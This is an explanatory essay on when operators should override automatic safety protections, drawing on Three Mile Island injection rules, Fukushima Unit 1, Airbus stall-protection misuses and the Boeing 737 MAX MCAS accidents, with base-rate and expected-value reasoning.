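The 50°F margin is strict. Fifteen seconds into the accident, before the system had lost much water, the hot leg was at 611°F and 2,147 pounds per square inch, only about 35 degrees below boiling. A reactor with no leak can therefore fail the test until it has cooled slightly. The regulator chose to have crews run the pumps unnecessarily in many minor events so that no crew would stop them too early in a serious one.

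The temperature condition is outcome-based, so it applies whether a pipe has broken or a valve has stuck. A cause-based condition, such as "keep injecting if the reactor has a leak", would have been useless at TMI, because the crew didn't realize for more than two hours that the reactor was leaking. To use the temperature condition, operators needed a convenient way to check how close the water was to boiling. The regulator's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) recommended a permanent display of this margin, in advice that the NRC attached to the April 21 bulletin.

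### What the rule got wrong

Fifteen months later, in a letter to the NRC's chairman, the same committee criticized the rule for guarding against only one of the two errors (ACRS, 1980). It pointed out that the conditions prevented crews from stopping injection while the core needed it, but did not address when crews should stop injection that the core no longer needed.

Unneeded injection can waste money, stress metal, and cause valves and pumps to fail. If the pumps keep filling the system, water eventually goes out through relief valves, which may fail when they have to pass liquid. A valve that sticks open creates the kind of leak the pumps are meant to compensate for. Westinghouse had also reported that the pumps at a number of plants could fail if operators left them running against high pressure with little flow. All the redundant pumps could then fail for the same reason.

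The committee named three events in which the new rules had affected what happened. At North Anna in Virginia, on September 25, 1979, a turbine problem led to a reactor shutdown, and low pressure started injection automatically during the recovery, as NRC investigators reported. A week later, a steam generator tube broke at Prairie Island in Minnesota. The third event was at Arkansas Nuclear One in January 1980. A rule that favors injection is hard to apply to a broken tube, because reactor water leaks through the break as long as the reactor's pressure is higher than the steam generator's. The crew has to lower the reactor's pressure, but the injection pumps keep it high. By the time of the letter, the criteria had changed somewhat in response to these events.

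The NRC reversed a related instruction within months. Its April bulletins had required crews to keep some of the large pumps that circulate water through the core running during injection, because the damage at TMI had followed the shutdown of the last one. The suppliers then calculated that running these pumps during certain small leaks would drive more water out of the break. On July 26, the NRC's *Bulletins 79-05C & 79-06C* (1979) required operators to stop all the circulation pumps immediately if the reactor shut down and low pressure started injection.

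The entry condition for this order was also outcome-based, and crews recognized it easily. By July 1980 they had stopped the pumps in four events, none of which was a leak from the reactor's cooling system. All four began on the steam side of the plant, where a disturbance can cool the reactor's water and, like a leak, lower its pressure. The mistaken shutdowns caused no significant damage, although at many plants they removed the normal means of controlling pressure. ACRS called the hope of clearly separating the two kinds of event "quite optimistic" and noted that recent experiments cast doubt on the calculations behind the order.

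Four events are a small sample, but they illustrate the base-rate problem from the invented fleet. An outcome-based condition is easy to apply because it ignores the cause, but this also means that harmless events that look like the dangerous one will meet it.

The reversal is also evidence both for and against written rules. Hundreds of operators would have followed the April instruction, and for some leaks it would have made things worse. But the regulator could correct all of them with a three-page bulletin, whereas correcting the instincts of that many people takes years.

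### From events to symptoms

Before TMI, emergency procedures were mostly event-based, with separate ones for accidents such as a broken steam line or a broken steam generator tube. The crew had to work out which accident they were in before they could open the matching procedure. A wrong diagnosis led to the wrong instructions, and a combination of failures might not match any procedure. The TMI crew later described the accident as a combination they had never met in the plant or on the simulator.

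The regulator's reviews had missed this weakness. According to the NRC's *TMI-2 Lessons Learned Task Force Final Report* (1979), earlier reviews of emergency procedures had not specifically checked whether the instructions were compatible with the systems' design, or involved human factors specialists. The task force wanted teams from several disciplines to review every plant's procedures. It also wanted each control room to display a small set of measurements that define whether the plant is safe, including the amount of water in the reactor.

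Over the following years, the industry rewrote its procedures around symptoms. In the Westinghouse version, the crew monitors six safety functions in order of priority: keeping the chain reaction stopped, cooling the core, removing heat through the steam generators, protecting the vessel, protecting the containment building, and keeping enough water in the system. For each function, the crew answers a short series of yes-or-no questions about instrument readings to arrive at a color. Red means the crew must leave their current procedure and restore that function, even if they don't know what has gone wrong.

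These procedures still include some diagnosis. A crew that correctly identifies a broken steam generator tube can recover faster, and the procedures direct it to do so. But somebody also keeps working through the questions on the six functions, so a wrong diagnosis no longer goes unchecked. This division makes sense because an outcome-based condition can replace a diagnosis when the same action is right for every likely cause. For example, if the water is close to boiling, the core needs more of it, whatever the reason. Diagnosis is still necessary when different causes call for different actions.

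The conditions for stopping injection have also changed. Today's generic guidelines for Westinghouse plants no longer include the 20-minute wait, but they require four conditions to be met together: the water leaving the core is below boiling by a margin that each plant calculates for its own instruments, the steam generators have enough water or are receiving enough, the reactor's pressure is stable or rising, and the pressurizer level is above a minimum. If the margin disappears or the level can't be held, the crew restarts the pumps. Crews also still have the authority, described earlier, to depart from their license in an emergency.

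The pressurizer level, the reading that misled the TMI crew, is still one of the conditions, but it can no longer justify stopping the pumps on its own. Four and a half minutes into the accident, the level would have met its condition. The other three conditions would have kept injection on, because the pressure was falling, the steam generators had boiled dry, and the water was about a minute from boiling.

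### When the protection itself would do the damage

Boiling-water reactors have a protection that crews must disable in one kind of emergency. If the water in the reactor vessel falls very low and a low-pressure pump is ready, a timer runs for about two minutes, then relief valves open to release the pressure. This automatic depressurization lets the low-pressure pumps flood the core, which can save the reactor after a pipe break.

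Automatic depressurization is dangerous if the control rods fail to go in and the chain reaction continues. In that case, the crew injects boron and deliberately lowers the water level. With less water in the vessel, less flows through the core and more steam bubbles form there, which slows the reaction. But the low level can trigger automatic depressurization. The low-pressure pumps would then pour in large amounts of cold water without boron, speeding the reaction up again, and the power surge could damage the fuel. Under the procedures, the crew therefore disables ("inhibits") automatic depressurization before it can start. Many plants have a switch for this.

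In this scenario, the instruments correctly show that the water is low, but the crew has lowered it on purpose. A machine that checked its own sensors would find no faults and would go ahead with its automatic response. The designers' assumption that low water means a leak is wrong here, and engineers could recognize that in advance more easily than a crew could in two minutes.

The entry condition is a good one because the crew can check it from the reactor's power and the positions of the rods after the shutdown signal, without knowing why the rods have stuck. Such a failure occurred in June 1980, when 76 of the 185 control rods at Browns Ferry Unit 3, in Alabama, failed to go in fully during a planned shutdown. The crew needed repeated attempts to insert them.

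Once operators disable the automatic depressurization, they have to do its job themselves. If they can't keep the water above a stated minimum, they must stop most of the pumps, open the valves by hand, and then refill the vessel slowly. If they forget to open the valves, the core could be left uncovered at a pressure too high for the low-pressure pumps. Operators can therefore make a serious error either by failing to disable the protection or by failing to depressurize by hand when needed. Analysis and simulator training support this trade-off, but real events are too rare to show how often crews would get both steps right.

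### Fukushima Unit 1

At Fukushima, a written limit contributed to a decision that looked reasonable but turned out very badly. An earthquake struck at 2:46 p.m. on March 11, 2011. Unit 1, a boiling-water reactor, shut down, and its two isolation condensers started automatically at 2:52. In an isolation condenser, steam from the reactor passes through a tank of cool water, condenses, and flows back by gravity, without pumps.

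The condensers cooled the reactor quickly, and at about 3:03 the operators stopped both. The plant's procedures limited cooling to 55°C (about 100°F) an hour to protect the vessel from thermal stress. The operators then used one condenser intermittently, opening and closing a valve to control the pressure. They closed it for the last time at about 3:34. About three minutes later, the tsunami began to knock out the plant's power, including the batteries that ran the instruments and valve controls. The operators could no longer open the valve from the control room or see whether it was open. The core began to melt that evening.

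The plant's owner, TEPCO, attributed the first shutdown of the condensers to the cooling limit. Several operators told Japan's parliamentary inquiry that they had been checking whether the rapid fall in pressure came from a leak. On either account, the decision was defensible at 3:03. The emergency generators were running, and the crew had stopped the condensers in a way they could reverse by turning a switch, until the tsunami made that impossible.

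Leaving the condensers on might not have saved the core. The protection against pipe breaks was designed to close the valves in the condenser lines if control power was lost, so it might have stopped the cooling anyway when the power failed. Some battery power returned after 6 p.m. The operators opened the valve, then closed it within minutes because they feared that the condenser's tank had run dry. Later inspection found the tank more than half full. The fuel was probably already overheating when they closed the valve, so closing it may have made little difference.

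The cooling limit protects the vessel, which the NRC used as its example when it allowed overrides in 1979. But cooling a vessel too fast once usually means an inspection and an engineering assessment, while losing all cooling, the other danger at Fukushima, destroys the core within hours. The limit was also based on the reactor's temperature at that moment, not on what the plant might lose next. The earthquake had already cut outside power, and the authorities had issued a tsunami warning.

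A better condition might require crews to keep at least one pump-free cooling system running whenever the plant depends on emergency power, even if the reactor cools faster than the normal limit. Most losses of outside power end harmlessly, so this rule would put avoidable stress on many reactor vessels to guard against a very rare disaster. The engineers who write the rule can calculate that stress in advance and decide how much to accept, which the crew at Fukushima had no time to do.

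## The Airbus procedure for switching off flight protections

Airliners fly often enough to give some evidence of how well crews follow written conditions for disabling a protection, whereas reactor emergencies are too rare. From December 2014, Airbus pilots had a narrow rule for disabling their stall protection. By July 2019, Airbus knew of six occasions on which crews had used the rule, and all six were mistakes.

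### Two aircraft with stuck probes

In November 2012, all the angle-of-attack probes on an A330 stuck during a climb. The autopilot disconnected, and as the aircraft gained speed, its stall protection activated. According to EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2013-0023* (2013), an order from the EU's aviation regulator, investigators suspected the cone-shaped cover plates fitted with the probes. EASA then withdrew its requirement for similar plates on the smaller A320 family.

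Airbus wrote an emergency procedure within weeks. The version in the *A318/A319/A320/A321 Airplane Flight Manual* (2012) told crews to stop gaining speed, level off at a safe altitude, and turn off two of the three units that supply air data. But EASA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2012-0264-E* (2012) applied the procedure only to aircraft with the conical plates. An airline that refitted the older flat plates had to remove the procedure from the manual. Two years later, probes froze on an A321 with flat plates, and its crew had no procedure to follow.

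That aircraft took off from Bilbao, Spain, in rain on November 5, 2014, with 109 people aboard. The German accident investigation bureau reconstructed the flight from its recorders (BFU, 2015). Eight minutes after takeoff, at about 19,500 feet and −35°C, two of the three probes froze at readings of about 4.5 degrees. This did no harm at first because the readings were below AlphaProt, the angle of attack at which the protection engages. But AlphaProt falls as the Mach number rises, so an aircraft that accelerates with a frozen probe can trigger the protection without any change in its actual angle of attack.

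The computers checked for faulty probes by comparing each reading with the average of all three and rejecting any that differed too much. However, as long as they accepted units 1 and 2, which were frozen, they used only those two for the protection, so the healthy third probe could not correct the error. About a minute after the false activation began, the third probe's reading had moved so far from the other two that the computers rejected it. On the A330, none of the probes had been healthy.

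The A321's commander noticed the protection's threshold speed rising unusually fast on the display. The co-pilot reduced the rate of climb to let the aircraft accelerate. This lowered AlphaProt further, although it would have helped an aircraft that was really too slow. The co-pilot then disconnected the autopilot at Mach 0.675, when AlphaProt was 4.2 degrees and the computers' angle-of-attack reading was 0.3 degrees above it. The protection activated at once and lowered the nose, whereas with the autopilot on it would have activated only when the reading was a full degree above AlphaProt.

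The co-pilot pulled the stick up to three-quarters of the way back over 15 seconds, but the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet a minute. About 45 seconds after disconnecting the autopilot, the co-pilot said the aircraft was barely responding. The commander took over and pulled the stick fully back, and the nose came up. The aircraft leveled off at 27,000 feet after losing about 4,000 feet, and the commander had to keep the stick more than halfway back to hold it there.

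Full back stick worked because it commands AlphaMax, the highest angle of attack the protection allows, which was 5.8 degrees when the descent began. But AlphaMax falls as the Mach number rises. If it drops below the frozen reading, even full back stick commands a smaller angle than that reading, so the computers keep lowering the nose. The dive adds speed, which lowers both thresholds further.

The crew searched the handbook and found nothing that applied. A maintenance display showed a fault in probe 3, the healthy one. Technicians on the ground suggested turning off unit 3 if necessary, but this made no difference. From the readings the aircraft had transmitted, the technicians then realized that probes 1 and 2 might be frozen. The crew turned off unit 2 at 8:59, about 55 minutes after the false activation began. Because the computers had already rejected unit 3, they reverted to the simpler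 control mode without stall protection, and the pilots could stop pulling back. The manufacturer later examined the probes with the BFU present and found no damage or contamination that explained the blockage.

### What the 2014 procedure asked of pilots

Airbus issued a new procedure on December 8, and EASA made it mandatory within days. EASA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2014-0267-E* (2014) required airlines flying the A330 and A340 to add the procedure to the manual before the next flight and to inform every crew. A similar order covered the A320 family. This time, the requirement applied regardless of which cover plates an aircraft had.

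Crews again had to leave one air data unit on and turn the other two off. Because the protection cannot work with a single unit, they didn't have to know which probes had frozen. The A321 crew had needed most of an hour, and help from the ground, to work that out. Turning off the two units also disabled the other protections, the autopilot and the automatic control of thrust.

Crews were to act immediately when they met the outcome-based condition quoted at the start: a continuous nose-down movement that full back stick cannot stop, above the lowest speed the crew may normally select. This is a strong sign that the protection is wrong, because an aircraft flying steadily above that speed should not be close to a stall, and the protection should push the nose down only when a stall is close.

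But the condition would not have covered the A321 flight that prompted the rule, because full back stick did stop that descent. Under that condition alone, the crew would have had to keep holding the stick back. Airbus therefore added "preventive" conditions, meant to detect a frozen probe before the protection acted on its readings.

Pilots read these conditions from the speed scale on their main display, where two strips mark the speeds at which the wing would reach AlphaProt and AlphaMax. On an A330 or A340, the AlphaProt strip had to rise continuously past a reference speed called green dot while the Mach number was increasing in steady, wings-level flight. On the A320 family, either the AlphaMax strip had to completely cover the AlphaProt strip in steady, wings-level flight, or the AlphaProt strip had to jump by more than 30 knots during a turn or pitch change with the autopilot on and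 the speedbrakes retracted.

The qualifications are essential because they distinguish a frozen probe from an ordinary maneuver, which can also make the strip rise. In a turn or a pull-up, the wing has to carry more than the aircraft's weight, so it reaches any given angle of attack at a higher speed. That speed rises roughly with the square root of the load factor. At 1.6 g, a strip that is normally at 200 knots would rise to about 253.

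### The six misuses

Airbus' *Safety first #28* (2019), an issue of the manufacturer's safety magazine, describes all six cases.

| Cases | What happened | What the crew got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The aircraft was already in the simpler control mode | There was no active stall protection to disable |
| 2 | On A320-family aircraft, the strip rose 20 knots during a turn with the autopilot on | A rise of 20 knots is normal, and the condition required more than 30 |
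| 3 | The pilots took over during an overspeed and pulled the nose up hard | Overspeed was not an entry condition, and pulling up makes a healthy strip rise |

Airbus describes one of the overspeed cases in detail without naming the flight. The details match South African Airways flight 260, an A340 from Johannesburg that was approaching Frankfurt on November 6, 2018. AeroInside's *SAA A346 over Switzerland on Nov 6th 2018, overspeed, dual ADR failure* relays the BFU's findings, which give a fuller sequence of events.

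The aircraft was cruising over the Alps at 38,000 feet and Mach 0.82 when its tailwind dropped by 41 knots in 14 seconds. Its airspeed rose past the limit of Mach 0.86, and the overspeed warning sounded. Four seconds later the captain disconnected the autopilot, then raised the nose from 3.5 to 11 degrees. This produced a load of 1.6 g and a climb of up to 5,700 feet a minute. The crew also selected a target of Mach 0.7, below the lowest speed they should have selected, so the automatic thrust control kept the engines at idle.

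The first officer saw the AlphaProt strip rise rapidly and suspected that the stall protection was malfunctioning. The captain ordered two air data units off about 15 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, or 19 seconds after the warning. The automatic thrust control also disconnected, leaving the engines at idle until someone moved the levers 32 seconds later.

The aircraft kept climbing and slowing. Near 40,000 feet, its speed was down to 203 knots and the first of four stall warnings sounded. The pilots alternately pushed and pulled on the stick, and according to *A346, en route, Clariden Switzerland, 2018*, they did not follow the correct recovery procedure until the fourth warning. They declared an emergency and temporarily lost control, at one point descending at 6,600 feet a minute. After losing about 6,000 feet, they stabilized the aircraft at 34,000 feet, then switched the two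 units back on and re-engaged the autopilot about five minutes after the trouble had started.

Nothing on the aircraft had failed. The strip had risen past green dot, as the preventive condition required, but the aircraft was in a hard pull-up and its Mach number was not increasing. The immediate condition wasn't met either, because the aircraft was climbing. The first officer mistook the effect of the captain's pull for a fault, and the crew disabled the stall protection just as they were about to need it.

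The crew also had time to check. The procedure required immediate action only for the uncontrollable nose-down movement, and a crew acting on the preventive conditions could confirm every item first. Airbus's simulations suggest that the crew didn't need to intervene, because the autopilot would have stayed on and held the flight path.

The captain had only 16.5 hours on this type of aircraft and had finished training for it eight days earlier. But the first officer, who misread the strip, had more than 5,000 hours on it. The BFU also thought it very likely that the captain mistook the sudden deceleration for the nose dropping, which may explain the strong pull.

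### Training for a failure that never happened

Airbus suspects that simulator training contributed to the overspeed cases. Some airlines used an exercise in which the instructor completely and simultaneously blocked two of the three pitot tubes, which measure the pressure of the oncoming air so that the aircraft can calculate its speed. As the simulated aircraft climbed, both blocked tubes gave the same false, steadily rising speed, and the computers rejected the correct speed from the third. The high-speed protection then pulled the nose up, and pilots could not stop it even by pushing the stick fully forward. Instructors taught them to recover by turning off two air data units.

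No airline has reported this failure in service. Real blockages don't all start at the same instant and stay identical, so the readings disagree and the computers leave the protected mode automatically. Pilots also had a procedure for unreliable airspeed, which they should have started long before the simulated aircraft became uncontrollable. The exercise could instead teach them to turn off two units when a strange pitch movement follows an overspeed warning. Airbus adds that the fright from the exercise could stay with pilots and destroy their trust in the protections.

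Three of the six misuses came during an overspeed, which fits this explanation, but Airbus offers it only as a possibility and does not report whether any of those three crews had flown the exercise. News24's *SAA flight came close to stalling at high altitude* (2023) reports a different training problem: the BFU investigation found that the A340's pilots had trained on outdated software.

Airbus removed the double blockage from its simulator package. It also told airlines not to practice the 2014 procedure in simulators, because the simulators of the time couldn't reproduce the real failure. This avoided teaching pilots false lessons, but they had to learn an emergency action from documents and videos, without seeing the failure they were supposed to recognize.

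### How strong the sign has to be

By the threshold given earlier, disabling a protection is better when the chance that it activated falsely exceeds *U*/(*U* + *M*), where *U* is the harm from disabling it when it should stay on and *M* is the harm from leaving it on when it should be disabled.

If, for illustration, a crew that leaves a false activation alone crashes half the time, and a crew that wrongly disables the protection crashes once in 1,000 times, then disabling it is safer whenever the chance that the activation is false exceeds about 0.2%. A crew with even a slight suspicion of a false activation would seem right to disable the protection.

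The fault is so rare, however, that even a slight suspicion needs very strong evidence. Airbus counted one false activation in more than 300 million flight hours on aircraft with flat plates. Assuming two hours per flight, that is one in 150 million flights. Under Bayes' rule, a sign multiplies the odds of a fault by how many times more likely the sign is with the fault than without it. To raise the odds from 1 in 150 million to 1 in 500, the sign must be 300,000 times as likely with the fault. Even if it appears every time the fault occurs, it must appear on no more than about one in 300,000 flights without the fault.

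A strip that rises after a pilot takes over in an overspeed is not nearly strong enough evidence to justify disabling the protections. In data from over a million flights, Airbus found about one overspeed per 1,400 flights, and crews disconnected the autopilot in a quarter of those cases, or once per 5,600 flights. If only a tenth of those pilots pull hard enough to move the strip noticeably, it rises without a fault once in 56,000 flights, which is more than five times too often. The A340's crew would have been wrong to act on it, even though the assumed harms strongly favor disabling the protections.

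Collision warnings in cars have the same base-rate problem, as *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* explains.

### Whether the rule was worth having

It doesn't follow that Airbus should never have issued the procedure. A crew can be wrong to use a rule on a particular flight even though the rule makes the fleet safer. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed a way to decide whether a person or a machine should detect a failure, based on expected value. Their method requires the prior probability of the failure, the rates at which each candidate misses failures and raises false alarms, and the costs and benefits of wrong and right decisions. If right decisions cost nothing, the expected harm per flight is

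*f* × *m* × *M* + (1 − *f*) × *a* × *U*

where *f* is the chance of the fault, *m* the share of faults missed, and *a* the chance of disabling the protection on a flight without the fault.

The same calculation works for the whole period in which the procedure was in force. Suppose the fleet flew 100 million hours. At Airbus's rate, the expected number of false activations is about 0.33. If crews facing one would have crashed half the time without the procedure and never with it, the procedure prevented an expected 0.17 crashes. At one crash per 1,000 misuses, the six misuses caused an expected 0.006. On these figures the procedure was clearly worth having, even though its record was six misuses and no correct uses.

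The answer changes if wrongly disabling the protection leads to a crash more than about once in 36 times. In one of the six known misuses, the aircraft came close to a stall at high altitude, so the assumed rate of 1 in 1,000 may be too low. The assumption that half of false activations end in a crash may be too pessimistic, since both crews that had one survived, and the A321's crew did so without a procedure. The case for the rule depends on these two unmeasured figures.

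Airbus's count can't be used to calculate how often pilots misjudge the sign. The six misuses come from reports between December 2014 and July 2019, while the single fault comes from the much longer history of aircraft with flat plates. The 300 million are flight hours, not times a crew considered the procedure. An error rate would also require data on how often pilots saw the strip rise and correctly did nothing.

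The fault rate is also uncertain. With only one event, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about one fault in 54 million hours to one in 12 billion. The absence of correct uses is therefore unsurprising and is little evidence of whether crews would have recognized a real case.

The number of unreported events is unknown. A crew that turned off two units, noticed the mistake and switched them back on may never have reported it. Probes may also have frozen and thawed without activating the protection. BFU received several analyses of how often single probes had given a constant reading in flight, but the analyses used different methods, and BFU had not yet worked out how likely a repeat of the A321 incident was.

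### A monitor instead of a procedure

EASA had called the 2014 procedure an interim measure. As part of the permanent fix, airlines had until the end of March 2017 to fit at least two probes of a model less likely to stick at a high angle. The US Department of Transportation likewise replaced its 2014 order on the emergency procedure with one requiring airlines to inspect and replace certain probes.

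The other part was new software for the flight control computers, with two checks. The first detects stuck probes, including several stuck at the same value, and rejects their data, so two frozen probes can no longer outvote a healthy one. The second is the "watchdog" mentioned earlier, which works at high speed and does not depend on what caused a false activation. Airbus intends it to catch false activations whose causes nobody has foreseen. The A380 and A350 already had both checks.

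The watchdog compares the protection's action with the aircraft's behavior, much as the pilots' immediate condition does, but a computer can check every item each time and is not startled by an overspeed warning. It also disables only the stall protection, whereas the crew had to give up several working functions to disable one faulty one. It could still disable a protection that is working properly, and by Sheridan and Parasuraman's test it should replace the crew only if its combined errors do less harm than theirs. Airbus gives no rate for such errors in its account of the fix. But the new probes and the first check should leave few faults for the watchdog to catch, so its conditions for acting can be strict.

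Airlines installed the software over several years. EASA's deadlines were June 2017 for the A320, December 2018 for the A330, November 2019 for the A340 (a year after the near-stall over the Alps), and January 2020 for the A318, A319 and A321. Once an aircraft had both the probes and the software, the procedure no longer applied to it. Airbus told airlines to remove it from the manuals immediately and make sure pilots knew not to use it, because a crew that remembered it could still turn off two working units.

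## The 737 MAX and the runaway stabilizer checklist

Unlike the six Airbus crews, who applied a procedure to a fault they didn't have, the crews of three Boeing 737 MAX flights in 2018 and 2019 faced a real fault. An automatic function kept pushing the nose down because one sensor was giving false readings. The cockpit already had a checklist that could stop it. One crew used the checklist and landed. The other two flights, Lion Air 610 and Ethiopian Airlines 302, crashed less than five months apart, killing all 346 people aboard.

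### One sensor and a repeating command

The horizontal stabilizer is the small wing at an aircraft's tail. On a 737, the whole stabilizer tilts to trim the aircraft, which means to set the pitch it holds when nobody pushes or pulls the control column. Pilots usually trim with thumb switches that run an electric motor, but they can also turn a large wheel beside their knees by hand. This wheel spins whenever the motor moves the stabilizer.

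The MAX has bigger engines than earlier 737s, and at a high angle of attack the engine housings tend to lift the nose. Boeing countered this with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilts the stabilizer to push the nose down. The pilot then has to pull harder to raise the angle of attack further, as US design rules require. According to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020), the order that let the MAX fly again, the angle should never be high enough in normal flight to trigger MCAS.

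The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US accidents, described the original logic in the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). It worked in four steps:

1. With the flaps retracted and the autopilot off, a computer compared the measured angle of attack with a threshold.
2. If the reading was too high, the computer trimmed the nose down for up to about ten seconds.
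3. If a pilot used the thumb switches, the automatic trim stopped and the pilot's command took over.
4. If the reading was still too high five seconds after the pilot released the switches, the computer trimmed the nose down again.

The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight, alternating between them, so a single bad reading could start the sequence. MCAS would have returned the stabilizer to its original position once the reading dropped, but the reading never dropped because the sensor was stuck on a high value.

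The FAA (2020) explains in its summary of the redesign that each new command from the computer moved the stabilizer by a fixed amount from its current position. Even a brief touch of the thumb switches allowed another command, while a pilot who never touched them would have faced only one. If, for example, the computer trims ten steps nose-down each time and the pilot takes back eight, the aircraft is ten steps out of trim after five rounds.

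Pulling on the column didn't stop MCAS either. On a 737, pulling back against nose-down trim normally cuts off the electric trim motor, but Boeing bypassed this feature for MCAS because MCAS has to work while the pilot is pulling. The crew at Nagoya also couldn't stop the automatic trim with the column.

### A condition written for a different fault

In a classic runaway, the trim motor keeps driving the stabilizer toward its limit. Boeing's checklist applied when uncommanded stabilizer movement "occurs continuously". The crew had to hold the column firmly, disconnect the autopilot and automatic thrust if they were on, set two cutout switches to CUTOUT, and trim by hand. The cutout switches disable MCAS, which the thumb switches override only temporarily.

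A false MCAS activation turned the trim wheel intermittently rather than continuously. The wheel moved for at most ten seconds, or less if the pilot trimmed against it, then paused for five seconds before starting again. Because the movement stopped whenever the pilot countered it, the trim could easily seem to be under control.

Pilots were also used to seeing the trim wheel turn by itself, because both the MAX and the previous 737 have a speed trim system that moves the stabilizer automatically in manual flight as the speed changes. They therefore had to rely on the word "continuously" in the checklist to tell a fault from routine operation.

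The checklist's condition described what the stabilizer was doing, so a crew could apply it without knowing that MCAS existed. Most crews didn't know, because Boeing had obtained the FAA's approval to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. But the wording described what happens when a motor keeps running. A pilot who read "continuously" literally could reasonably have decided that the checklist didn't cover movement that repeatedly stopped and restarted, although applying it would have been correct.

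### Three crews

On the Lion Air flight before the accident, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. The captain's stick shaker started at takeoff and continued for the whole flight, and the two pilots' displays showed different airspeeds and altitudes. The captain handed the flying to the first officer, whose instruments were working. This freed the captain to notice that the aircraft trimmed nose-down each time the first officer stopped trimming. An off-duty pilot was also in the cockpit.

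After several automatic inputs, the captain used the cutout switches to turn off the stabilizer motor. When the captain switched it back on, the problem returned almost immediately, so the captain cut it off again. This brief test gave the crew strong evidence at little risk, because they could reverse it at once. They trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

After landing, the captain told an engineer about the airspeed and altitude alerts and a warning light. But according to the Indonesian findings quoted in Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610*, the maintenance log did not mention the continuous stick shaker or the runaway stabilizer checklist. The next crew took over the aircraft without knowing that the previous crew had needed to disable the electric trim.

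The crew of Lion Air 610 took off from Jakarta on October 29, 2018, with the same sensor error. After two automatic trim inputs, the pilots extended the flaps for almost two minutes. This kept MCAS from acting, but they didn't know why the trimming had stopped. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS made more than 20 further inputs in six minutes. The pilots countered each one, but the last few only partly.

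About a minute before the crash, the Lion Air captain handed control to the first officer without mentioning the repeated trimming, according to *What The Lion Air Report Tells Us About MAX* (2019). The first officer's training records noted difficulty with manual flying. Near the end, the pilots were pulling with up to 100 pounds of force, Fortune (2018) reported. They had countered the automation more than 20 times but never used the cutout switches. This was a missed override because they left the automation on.

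Ethiopian Airlines 302 took off from Addis Ababa on March 10, 2019. Shortly after liftoff, its left angle-of-attack sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees above the right one. No airliner climbs out at such an angle, but MCAS had no check that rejected the reading. The captain only partly countered the first automatic input and fully countered the second, so the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down from the first. The pilots discussed the cutout switches and used them about 35 seconds after the first input began.

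The crew had identified the right action quickly, but the cutout switches only stopped the stabilizer where it was, so the pilots had to keep pulling to hold the nose up. The cutout switches had also disconnected the pilots' thumb switches, leaving only the hand wheel to move the stabilizer. On the previous 737, one cutout switch cut off the automatic commands and the other cut off the pilots' commands, although the checklist called for using both switches. On the MAX, either switch cut off both kinds of command.

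The first officer tried the hand wheel and said it wasn't working. The wheel gets harder to turn as speed rises because of the air pressing on the tail. The engines were still at takeoff thrust, pushing the aircraft past its maximum operating speed. The crew needed electric trim to relieve the force on the column, but turning it back on also reactivated MCAS.

About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder registered two brief nose-up commands from the thumb switches, which could have worked only if the crew had restored power to the trim motor. Five seconds later, MCAS trimmed the nose down for the last time. If the pilots had held the thumb switches until the force on the control column was gone and then cut the power again, they might have regained control. The recorded data don't explain why their inputs were so short.

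### What Boeing assumed and tested

Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would readily recognize uncommanded trim and counter it with normal control movements. It also assumed that they would immediately trim away the extra force on the column and follow a memorized procedure if necessary. These assumptions agreed with FAA guidance, and Boeing used them for all its models. With MCAS, however, trimming away the force allowed the system to issue its next command.

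Because Boeing assumed pilots would respond promptly, it rated an uncommanded activation in normal flight as "major", a category for failures that reduce control or raise workload, rather than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". A "major" rating did not require a second sensor. Boeing therefore relied on pilots to back up a single sensor without telling them about the function that used it.

Boeing tested its assumptions in a simulator by making the stabilizer move as MCAS would. The test pilots saw the wheel turn, felt the column get heavier, and saw the nose drop. Boeing told the NTSB that it wanted to evaluate their response whatever the cause of the movement. It therefore didn't simulate a faulty sensor, so the test pilots had no stick shaker and no airspeed or altitude alerts to deal with.

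Engineers can ignore the cause when they study how an aircraft moves, because a given stabilizer position has the same effect whatever produced it. But the cause also determines what else the crew sees and hears. In the real failure, before MCAS first moved the trim, the stick shaker warned of a stall and the airspeed alert pointed to a different checklist.

The simulator tests also left out repeated activations, according to the Indonesian findings reported by Insurance Journal (2019). Boeing had at least discussed them, according to company emails cited in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. In June 2016, after a test pilot found MCAS countering manual trim, an engineer asked whether this was a safety problem. A colleague didn't think so, except that a pilot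 fighting MCAS could "over time find themselves in a large mistrim".

Participants in a review meeting that month decided that a false high reading did not require a redesign, partly because other systems, such as the stick shaker, would also react. Boeing later told the FAA that its engineers and test pilots had judged repeated MCAS activations no worse than one. When Indonesian investigators tested repeated activations in a simulator, the control column became too heavy to move after two that the pilot did not correct.

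The NTSB concluded in 2019 that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alerts could affect pilots' responses. The three crews each reacted differently, and none reacted as Boeing had assumed. The board noted that several alerts at once raise workload and make it harder to pick the right procedure, which research on stress also supports.

It made seven recommendations to the FAA. Two would require manufacturers to account for every alert that might accompany a failure, first on the MAX and then on all other US-certified airliners, and to change the design, procedures or training where pilots might not respond as assumed. A third was to alert foreign regulators. Two more were for validated methods of testing assumptions about pilots, and for rules requiring those methods. The last two were for cockpit systems that show a crew which action comes first when many alerts sound together.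 Such systems would help even with a badly worded checklist, because a crew has to choose a checklist before it can read its condition.

### Four seconds or ten

Boeing had evidence that some pilots would respond slowly. In a 2012 simulator assessment, one of its test pilots, helped by good teamwork, dealt with runaway trim in about four seconds. Another took more than ten seconds to reach the cutout switches and found the result "catastrophic". The engineer who reported this asked colleagues whether they should assume that "not all pilots will recognize it quickly enough".

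Six internal Boeing documents from 2015 to 2018 repeated the finding that a pilot typically reacted in about four seconds, and that a reaction longer than ten seconds was catastrophic because the pilot couldn't stop the aircraft from overspeeding. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no sign that Boeing had told the FAA about it. The MAX program's manager and chief engineer told the committee they hadn't known about it.

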